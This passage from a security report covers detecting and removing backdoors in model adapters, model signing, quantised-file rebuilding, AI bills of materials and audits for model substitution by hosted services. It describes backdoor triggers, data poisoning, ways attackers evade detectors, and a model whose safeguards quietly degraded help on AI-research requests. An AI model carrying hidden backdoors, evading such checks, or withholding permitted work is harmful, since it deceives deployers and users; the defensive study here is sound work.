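*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each request while an adapter is in use, whereas a scanner that judges the whole adapter leaves the company to decide whether to discard it. LoRAScan assumes that the base model is sound. An adapter adds small tables of weights at many places in the model. LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of these places where activity varies least. A trigger causes a spike in activity there, concentrated on a few tokens, and LoRAScan rejects any request whose spike is too large. The check takes about 30 milliseconds.

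On 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered requests and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. At that rate, a company with 10,000 clean invoices a month would have to process about 341 by hand, which may be acceptable if it lets the company use an adapter from a stranger. Obidov and colleagues chose a threshold that would reject about one clean request in 1,000 if the scores followed a bell curve. The actual rate was about 34 times that, so the company should measure the rate on its own invoices.

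LoRAScan needs the adapter as a separate file, because merging it into the model dilutes the signal. Obidov and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to smooth out the spikes.

### Removing a backdoor

A company could also assume that every downloaded model may contain a backdoor and try to remove it. The usual method is further training on clean data, which gave very mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Obidov and colleagues compared it with six other methods on their 75 adapters. Before any removal attempt, the backdoors worked on 97.36% of triggered requests. Further training on clean data reduced this to 9.09%. The other six methods, which included deleting less important weights, quantisation and changing how the model selects its words, reduced the rate only to 91.16% on average.

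Fine-tuning sometimes made a model less safe. Before fine-tuning, one Llama model complied with about 3% of harmful requests when no trigger was present. Afterwards it complied with 52%, with or without the trigger. The backdoor had weakened partly because the model now complied more often without the trigger.

Latent adversarial training is meant to remove a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger. Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, so it has to find the trigger or something like it. The latent version searches instead for the change to the model's internal activations that does the most damage, and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. That change may resemble the trigger's internal effect, but this isn't guaranteed. CROW, one of the six treatments that Obidov and colleagues tested, also trains a model to withstand internal disturbances,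 and it left the backdoors almost intact. This result is a reason for caution about latent adversarial training, but it doesn't show that the method would fail, because CROW has a different training objective.

Another approach is to merge several fine-tunes of the same base model by averaging their weights. If the base model has weights *W* and the fine-tunes change them by Δ₁ to Δₖ, the merged model has the weights

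W + (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.

Merging *k* fine-tunes shrinks a change found in only one of them to 1/*k* of its size but keeps a change they all share at full size. Merging can therefore weaken a backdoor that one careless or malicious publisher added. It doesn't weaken a backdoor in *W* or one that every fine-tune picked up from the same poisoned dataset. Even when merging three fine-tunes cuts a backdoor to a third of its original strength, the backdoor may still work.

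Researchers can measure whether a removal method worked because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't run the same test, so it would need a proof that the backdoor is gone.

### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) provides such a proof for some tasks. It covers even undetectable backdoors, and the deployer never has to find out whether the model has one. The paper compares the method to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

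The idea comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers on a clock face with *n* hours, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute

(x + u) + (y − u).

The *u* cancels out, so the correct result is still *x* + *y*, but the program receives only inputs scrambled by a random number. It gets all three operations right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

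A backdoored model is like a faulty program whose errors occur exactly where the attacker wants them. One defence replaces the attacker's input with several random ones and computes the answer from the model's outputs on those, so the trigger never reaches the model. Querying the model on slightly altered copies of the input would not be enough, because an attacker can make the model give wrong answers on every input near the one he plans to use.

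This works only if the correct answers follow a pattern that links one input to others. The proofs cover three kinds of function:

- Nearly linear functions, where the answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The method corrects one answer at a time.
- Functions close to a polynomial, which can also multiply inputs together. Here too, it corrects one answer at a time.
- Yes-or-no functions that are close to "Fourier-heavy". Any yes-or-no function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether the number of ones in some group of bits is odd or even. In a Fourier-heavy function, the parities that matter have large weights. A backdoor that affects few inputs can hardly change a large weight, so the method can find these weights and build a whole new model from them. Shallow decision trees are an example.

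The repaired answers are accurate on average and practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The assumptions are about the true answers, not the model, so a malicious supplier can't violate them. The methods also need only the model's replies, so they would work on a hosted model.

Reading an invoice fits none of the three categories. There is no known way to work out the right bank account for one invoice from a model's answers about randomly chosen other invoices. The invoice total is a linear function of its line amounts, but the company can add those up with an ordinary program.

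## What do signatures and bills of materials prove?

A company that can't tell from the weights whether its model is sound can still ask who made the files, what went into them, and whether anyone has changed them since. Model signing uses a cryptographic signature to tie a set of model files to a publisher. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Both address provenance without testing how the model behaves.

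### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers a whole folder of files. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.
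2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's secret key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and evidence of the signer's identity in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. After downloading the folder, the deployer's program hashes every file again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the signer is the one the deployer expected.

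The manifest can include the configuration files and the chat template as well as the weights. Verification then fails if a middleman poisons the template of a signed model.

A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary long-lived key, but someone then has to guard the key for years. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the open-source signing project Sigstore recommends its own alternative. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a public log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, provided somebody is watching the log.

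Checking the signer's identity is essential because anyone can sign a model. A fraudster who signs a malicious model with his own account produces a valid signature. The verification tool therefore requires the deployer to enter the expected signer's identity, which the deployer should not copy from the page that offers the model.

Verification also takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a model ten times as large would take over four minutes. A company might accept this delay once, after the download, but a single check doesn't protect against an employee who later alters the file on the company's disk. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the graphics processor, which made it up to 269 times faster, so a company could check the model every time it loads.

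### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then checks them with a free tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same site as the model, so an intruder who took over the site could replace all three. A customer who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change. One of the signed models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but the customer still has to trust NVIDIA's claim that the weights came from Meta.

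OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs each model during upload, using the author's Kaggle account as the identity. This should help adoption because authors don't have to do anything, but every signature then depends on Kaggle to identify the author correctly. An intruder who controlled Kaggle's login system could sign a model in any author's name, although the public log would record the signature.

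Publishers on Hugging Face can sign their models themselves. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that the company signs all its Granite 4.0 models there, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls signing "an experimental feature". If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had altered a Granite model, its files would no longer have matched IBM's signature, and the agents could not have made a new IBM signature without access to IBM's signing identity.

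Signatures protect only deployers who verify them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub projects that use models flagged by a security scanner. None of the recurring coding patterns it found included a check of the model's provenance. Because the study selected projects that use flagged models, their developers may be less careful than most, and some companies may verify signatures in a separate program. Even so, the result suggests that few developers would notice a missing signature.

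### What a valid signature stops

The table assumes that the deployer verifies the signature and knows which signer to expect.

| Attack | Does the signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes a file on the download site or on its way to the deployer | Yes |
| A stranger registers an abandoned publisher name and uploads another model | Yes, unless the stranger also obtains the old signing identity |
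| A fraudster imitates a famous release under a similar name | Yes |
| A middleman adds a backdoor while quantising the model | No, the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file |
| A thief signs with the publisher's stolen key or account | No, but a public log may reveal it |
| An outsider poisons the web pages that an honest developer trains on | No |
| The publisher signs a model that it has backdoored itself | No |

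When a publisher signs its own backdoored model, verification succeeds because the files are the ones the publisher meant to release. The account that published the Mir2k models with the hidden Windows trojan could have signed every version. A signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny responsibility later, which may deter a company with a reputation to lose but does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

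### Can anyone rebuild a quantised file?

A signature on the original weights is of little use to a deployer who runs a different file. People who run models on their own computers typically download a quantised version, often from a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026) start from this practice in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, though they don't measure how common it is. They ask whether an outsider can confirm that such a file came from the original weights.

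Software engineers have a good method for this, called reproducible builds. Anyone can take a program's published source code, build the program again, and check that the result is identical to the published version bit for bit. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass this test. To do the same with a quantised model, an outsider needs to know everything that determines the file:

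Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here *Q* is the quantised file, *T* is the quantisation process, *W* is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor. *C* is a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. *M* is the chat template and other parts that aren't weights. *E* is the environment, including the version of the quantisation program, the compiler that built it and the processor type.

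Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. None recorded enough to meet their standard for an exact rebuild. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so no publisher could have met the standard by filling in the file's own fields. On a generous count, the build environment was the only thing missing from 148 of the 198. Some publishers put part of the missing information on the model card, where 19 named the version of the quantisation program but none named the compiler or the type of processor.

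The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most, and found that two settings missing from the model cards explained nearly all the failures. One was the recipe. A card might name only a standard format when the publisher had stored some tensors with more bits than that format normally uses. The recipe could be recovered from the finished file's header.

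The other setting was floating-point contraction, which determines how a processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1. If it does both operations before rounding, it gets 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09. During quantisation, such a difference can change the scale the program picks for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

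| Information used | Processor | Exact matches out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | x86 (Intel and AMD) or ARM (recent Apple computers) | 1 |
| Card and recipe, contraction off by default | x86 | 7 |
| Card and recipe, contraction on by default | ARM | 2 |
| Card and recipe, contraction switched off | ARM | 5 |

The one file that never matched came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the exact processor of the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the one the publisher had used. All eight files and another model they rebuilt successfully came from a single publisher, so the experiment shows that exact rebuilding is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

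Switching contraction off everywhere would remove most of the differences with almost no loss of model quality. In one test, it raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In July 2026, a developer proposed this setting for llama.cpp, the main program for making GGUF files, but the project had not adopted it by September.

The calibration file is a harder problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about five parts in 100,000, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, not just a description of how they made it.

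### Why signing the quantised file isn't enough

The volunteer who quantised the model could sign the result. That would prove who made the file, but not that he made it faithfully from the developer's weights. If he added a backdoor before signing, his signature would still be valid. The developer's signature covers only the original weights, so the only way to confirm that the new file was made faithfully from them is to repeat the quantisation.

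Honest builds on different machines produce slightly different files, but if a company accepts any rebuilt file that nearly matches, an attacker can make changes small enough to go undetected. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an honest change of build affected 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very small amounts. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small changes scattered at random could pass as normal variation. Targeted changes are more dangerous. By slightly altering the numbers for a single word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks did not detect the change. The attack worked on two of three prompts. Liu and Tsai raise the same objection to a draft internet standard that would record an error tolerance for each layer of a quantised model.

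Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered *m* of the file's *N* blocks, a check of *k* random blocks finds at least one altered block with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−km/N).

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, the company must check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is altered, the company must check 95% of the file for the same chance, so it might as well rebuild the whole file.

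Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of everything that went into the quantised file, including hashes of the weights and the calibration file, the recipe and the environment. Volunteers could then rebuild the quantised file and record in a public log whether their result matched. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a file that didn't match its list, and ordinary users would only have to check the log.

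Instead of waiting for this system, a deployer can download the developer's signed full-precision weights and quantise them itself, which llama.cpp can do on an ordinary processor. The deployer then depends on the developer and the quantisation software, but not on a stranger's file. Neither approach helps if the original weights are malicious. In the rounding attack by Egashira and colleagues, the developer prepares weights that become harmful when anyone quantises them honestly, so a rebuilt file would match and be just as harmful.

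### What goes into a bill of materials

Software companies already use bills of materials to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects their products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official support for extending them to AI to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA said they should cover models and their data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, divided into seven groups.

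| Group | Examples for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System | The path of the data from the emailed PDF to the banking software |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, and the model it came from |
| Datasets | The source, collection method and hash of the practice invoices |
| Infrastructure | Loading software and hardware |
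| Security | Input filters, and links to lists of known flaws |
| Performance indicators | Test scores for robustness, and how often the system is unavailable |

The list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French member of the group, expects it to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). If whoever writes a bill has no access to the model file, as with most hosted models, the guidance is to enter the hash as unknown. The list covers fine-tuning and distillation but doesn't mention quantisation, so a bill could satisfy every item and still omit the settings that Liu and Tsai needed.

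Most entries in a bill of materials prove only that somebody wrote them. The hash is an exception because anyone who has the file can recompute it. For the other entries, a signature identifies the bill's author and guards against later changes, but a publisher can still sign a false statement about the training data. The G7 group warns that a bill of materials is not enough on its own and must be used with tools that search for known flaws. If researchers announced that an adapter had a backdoor, a company with an accurate bill could search for the adapter's hash and learn within minutes whether it used that adapter, but the bill would not help it find a backdoor that nobody had reported.

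### How complete the bills are

Few models come with enough information to fill in a bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator collects what it can from a model's page and files, then scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

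Even 54 flatters the models. The score combines five categories, and multiplying each category's weight by its average completeness gives

20 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.82 + 30 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.68 ≈ 57,

which penalties for missing important fields reduce to about 54. The first two terms contribute 28 points and hardly vary between models. The first covers items such as the format and serial number of the bill, which describe the document rather than the model. The fourth term covers the information a deployer most needs, such as training data and known limitations, and models earned only a fifth of the available points.

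| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. Several other fields, including intended use and training details, were empty for every model. That probably reflects the generator as much as the publishers. Some model cards do describe intended use, so a generator that never finds it probably searches the wrong place.

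A high score is also weak evidence of trustworthiness. Many of the 269 models with the top score were GGUF conversions of well-known models, and outsiders can rarely verify the origin of such files. Someone who converts a model can match the completeness of the original developer's documentation by copying it.

### How flagged models spread

Good records matter because developers reuse models in other software and fine-tune them into new models. Nguyen and colleagues searched for 16,977 models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged and found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. In another search, they found 657 of the flagged models in 1,239 small web applications on Hugging Face. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, 43 of which the scanner had flagged too.

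One model for judging the mood of a text shows how this happens. It has had over 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 projects, five of which redistribute it in ready-made software packages. Only four of its 24 fine-tunes use safetensors, while the other 20 kept the older format, which can run code when loaded.

These numbers measure exposure, and nobody has shown that the projects suffered any harm. Many of the flagged models are probably harmless, since Protect AI flags any file that can run code. The most frequently used one was a test model that Hugging Face made. However, the count of descendants is probably too low, because it relies on publishers to name the parent model on their page. When a publisher leaves out the parent, a warning about it never reaches the people who use the fine-tuned model.

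### Testing where a model came from

A deployer that doubts a publisher's account of a model's origin can test it by comparing the model's weights with those of another model that has the same layout. The tester pairs the weights in matching positions and calculates their correlation. If the two models started training from separate random weights, the correlation should be close to zero. For *n* independent pairs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n, which is about 0.00024 for a table with 4,096 rows and columns (about 16.8 million weights). Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the correlation between a fine-tune and its parent stays close to one.

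The weights of a trained model aren't independent of one another, so this estimate of chance is too low. A permutation test avoids the problem. Training could equally well have produced the units inside a layer in any order. The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one model's units at random 999 times and measures the similarity again each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the highest similarity.

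A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units before release, so the tester has to match them up before comparing them. The test also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. It doesn't detect the link when a developer trains a new model from scratch on another model's answers.

When only the outputs are available, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. In 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that interprets images, as its own work. Users noticed that its code and structure closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Both models could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips, and they misread the same characters. MiniCPM's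 developers had scanned and labelled the strips themselves and had not published the data, so the Llama 3-V team could hardly have taught its model this skill independently. Two members of that team apologised and withdrew the model.

Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence if both developers could have used the same public data. A deployer that identifies the parent can apply the scanning methods that compare a fine-tune with its base model, and it will know that a later warning about the parent concerns its own system.

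### Attested training

Tests of origin examine a finished model to work out where it came from. An attestation, a signed statement about which program ran on which inputs, would record the process of making the model as it happens. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers sign statements about the data, code, software versions, settings and computer used in each training run, and tie them to the hash of the resulting model. A deployer would set up a gate that checks these statements, the file format and scan results before a model enters its systems, then admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for a person to examine.

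A strict gate would be impractical today because hardly any model comes with such statements, so a person would have to review most of them. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often this happens and how much delay it causes, but their paper is a proposal without results. They also acknowledge that these checks can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

A dishonest developer could sign false statements. Some processors make this harder by running a program in a protected area and signing a record that the owner of the machine can't forge. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that document training. AIBoMGen writes a signed bill of materials while the model trains, Atlas and Laminator rely on protected hardware, and AICert ties the settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. The same type of hardware can also attest which model answers a request to a hosted service.

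A flawless attestation proves that a particular program produced particular weights from particular data. If the data includes 250 poisoned web pages, their hashes will be correct and the model will still have the backdoor. The record becomes useful once somebody discovers the poisoned pages, because every developer with an attested dataset can check whether it contains them. A deployer can check only if the developer shares enough of the record. A hash of the whole dataset isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether a particular page is included.

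A developer can also tamper with the randomness used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor for random Fourier features does. Tan and colleagues include a hash of the random seed, the number from which a training program derives its random choices. The hash shows that nobody changed the seed afterwards, but not that the developer picked it honestly or that the program's random numbers came from it.

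## How can a customer tell which model a hosted service runs?

A signature shows who published a set of files, but the customer of a hosted model has no files to check. The invoice company sends a request naming the model it wants and gets text back. Without changing that name, the supplier can install a new version, quantise the weights, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), send some requests to a cheaper model, or switch the model off.

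### Changes behind an unchanged name

In spring 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chip company AMD who no longer trusted the tool with complex engineering. Many users suspected Anthropic was saving computing power.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes and denied any intention to degrade the model. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained this to users in the product. On 26 March it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasons for its actions. On 16 April a new line in the system prompt told the model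 to write no more than 25 words between actions, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April. The weights had not changed, so even a perfect check of the model's identity would not have detected a problem.

Those changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, but faults in 2025 did. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs at Anthropic, one of which misrouted 16% of requests meant for the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another affected requests to a smaller model for almost two weeks. Each bug produced different symptoms on different machines, which made users' reports hard to interpret.

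Suppliers also change a model's behaviour on purpose. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that made it less helpful on requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Anthropic did not tell users when this happened, and had disclosed the policy only in the long technical document released with the model. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after an outcry, the company apologised and promised to send such requests visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

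According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, barred all foreign nationals from using the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department.

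Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence, with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and sends them to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had to test it again in July, although the name was the same.

### Resellers

Unlike Anthropic, a reseller may not have the models it claims to sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it, often in countries where the developer does not offer its service. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who do not clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17.

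The researchers tested eight models on each of three services with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers fitted another model better than the advertised one. On two services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, and on the third, "GPT-4o mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B. Both are small open-weight models that are free to download.

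To measure how often LLMmap errs, the team set up six services of its own, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. In four cases, the better match was a newer or larger model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so resellers trying to save money can't explain all the mismatches.

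Ordinary exams are a poor way to detect a substituted model, because different models can get similar scores. On a set of hard science questions, the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. They differed clearly only in competition mathematics, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. Identity tests can also miss poor performance. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause. A customer therefore has to test both the model's identity and its performance on the company's work.

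### Testing whether two sets of answers have one source

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the method that most later audits build on or compete with. It tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, meaning that both sources give every possible answer with the same probability. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Collect reference answers to a set of prompts, several per prompt. They can come from downloaded weights, from the developer's own service when the suspect is a reseller, or from the same service at an earlier date.
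2. Send the same prompts to the suspect service.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance

D = S(reference, reference) + S(suspect, suspect) − 2 × S(reference, suspect),

where *S* is the average number of matches for pairs from the two named sources.

5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "suspect" many times and recalculate *D*. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, flag the service.

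Suppose two reference answers agree at 30 positions on average, as do two suspect answers. If a reference answer and a suspect answer also agree at 30, *D* is zero. If they agree at only 24, *D* is 12, because answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words). In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and some differed more than a completely different model's answers would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

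A customer that buys access to a closed model directly from its developer has no independent copy to compare it with, since nobody else has the weights. The customer can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones it has recorded. This can reveal a change, but not whether the model was the advertised one to begin with.

### How many requests it takes to catch a partial substitution

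A supplier that sends every request to a cheaper model is easier to catch than one that diverts one request in ten, because nine-tenths of the second supplier's answers still come from the promised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS, designed for both cases. It relies on language models being bad at producing random output. When a user asks for a random digit, different models tend to return different digits.

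IRIS first collects such answers from the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and learns which answers the advertised model rarely gives. One of these rare answers is a "tell". Let *e* be the share of requests that the supplier diverts, *q* the chance that a diverted request produces a tell, and *d* the risk of missing the fraud that the auditor will accept. If the genuine model never produces a tell, each request reveals the substitute with probability *e* × *q*. The chance that *n* requests reveal nothing is

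(1 − e × q)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n × e × q).

Setting this equal to *d* gives

n = ln(1/d) / (e × q).

If the supplier diverts 10% of requests and half of those are recognisable, an auditor needs about 60 requests (ln 20 / 0.05) for a 95% chance of catching at least one. This is the rule of three again, with a "failure" rate of 5%. Halving the share of requests diverted doubles the number needed, but cutting the risk of a miss from 5% to 0.5% raises it only from about 60 to 106.

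In practice, the genuine model sometimes produces tells too. If 1% of its responses contain one, an honest service has a 45% chance of showing at least one in 60 requests, so a single tell can't justify an accusation. The auditor can send 130 requests and flag the service only if four or more responses contain tells. The auditor would then flag an honest service about 4% of the time and the dishonest one about 95% of the time.

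The same count gives an estimate of how much the supplier diverts. If a fraction *f* of all answers are tells, and the genuine model produces them at rate *a*, then

e ≈ (f − a) / (q − a).

With 5.9% tells, this gives (0.059 − 0.01) / (0.5 − 0.01), or 10%. When the auditor knows the substitute, IRIS estimates the share of diverted requests to within four percentage points. Among commercial models that it could tell apart well enough, it detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. Detecting smaller diversions, or a substitute whose random numbers resemble the original's, takes many more requests.

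In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar signal. They ask a service to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each. An audit for full substitution takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

### When honest suppliers fail the test

Suppliers of the same open-weight model often run it differently. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and may penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. Few document these choices. Each choice changes the distribution of answers, so a test for equal distributions correctly reports a difference even when the supplier has not substituted a cheaper model. When IRIS compared suppliers of the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of real differences in quantisation and low-level software.

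Whether such a result counts as a false alarm depends on the company's purpose. A new system prompt matters as much as a new model if the company wants to know whether last month's tests of the invoice assistant still apply. But to accuse its supplier of fraud, it needs evidence that a change of settings could not explain. Three methods from 2026 are designed for this second purpose.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a service with facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Every good model gives the correct height of Mount Everest, and none gives a consistent answer about a hill that hardly appears in its training data. Between these extremes are facts about which one model repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong, while others give different answers. The auditor asks the official service for many obscure numbers, keeps the questions it answers consistently, and then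 puts them to the suspect service. Even a wrong answer helps identify the model if the official model always makes the same mistake.

In a test with 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was in the same price class or a cheaper one. In simulations where a supplier diverted 15% of requests, it detected the diversion 95% of the time. Fang and colleagues audited 28 models on six real reseller platforms, and seven of the models failed.

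*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its choice of tools instead of its words. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. Developers train these preferences into the weights, and an added system prompt seldom changes them. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of open-weight models in the main test and all pairs among nine OpenAI models. It also works when an agent's host returns only the action, without the accompanying text.

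*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, requires the weights of the advertised model, which the auditor runs on its own computer. For each answer from the suspect service, the auditor calculates how surprising the tokens are to the genuine model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The settings an honest provider chooses tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model produces a few answers that score high even after a temperature adjustment. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails the test if this count is higher than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 settings an honest provider might plausibly use.

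When 10% of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, the method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost always missed the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected this substitute when 10% of requests were diverted, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. A supplier that sells the previous release of a model as the current one may therefore be the hardest to catch.

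| Method | Reference | Size or cost of one audit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Weights, official service or earlier answers | About 250 requests, under $1 | 67% when the supplier adds a system prompt |
| KBF | Official service | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra | None in 46 trials, 30 of them with varied settings |
| AgentProv | Weights or official service | 1,000 requests | 7% when the supplier adds a system prompt |
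| API-TAIL | Weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest services |

Each newer method's developers measured its false alarms themselves, under different conditions, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues measured both the 67% and their own method's 7%, on only five models. Zero false alarms in 46 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%. A company that finds a mismatch should repeat the audit with a second method before it accuses anyone.

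### How a supplier could recognise an audit

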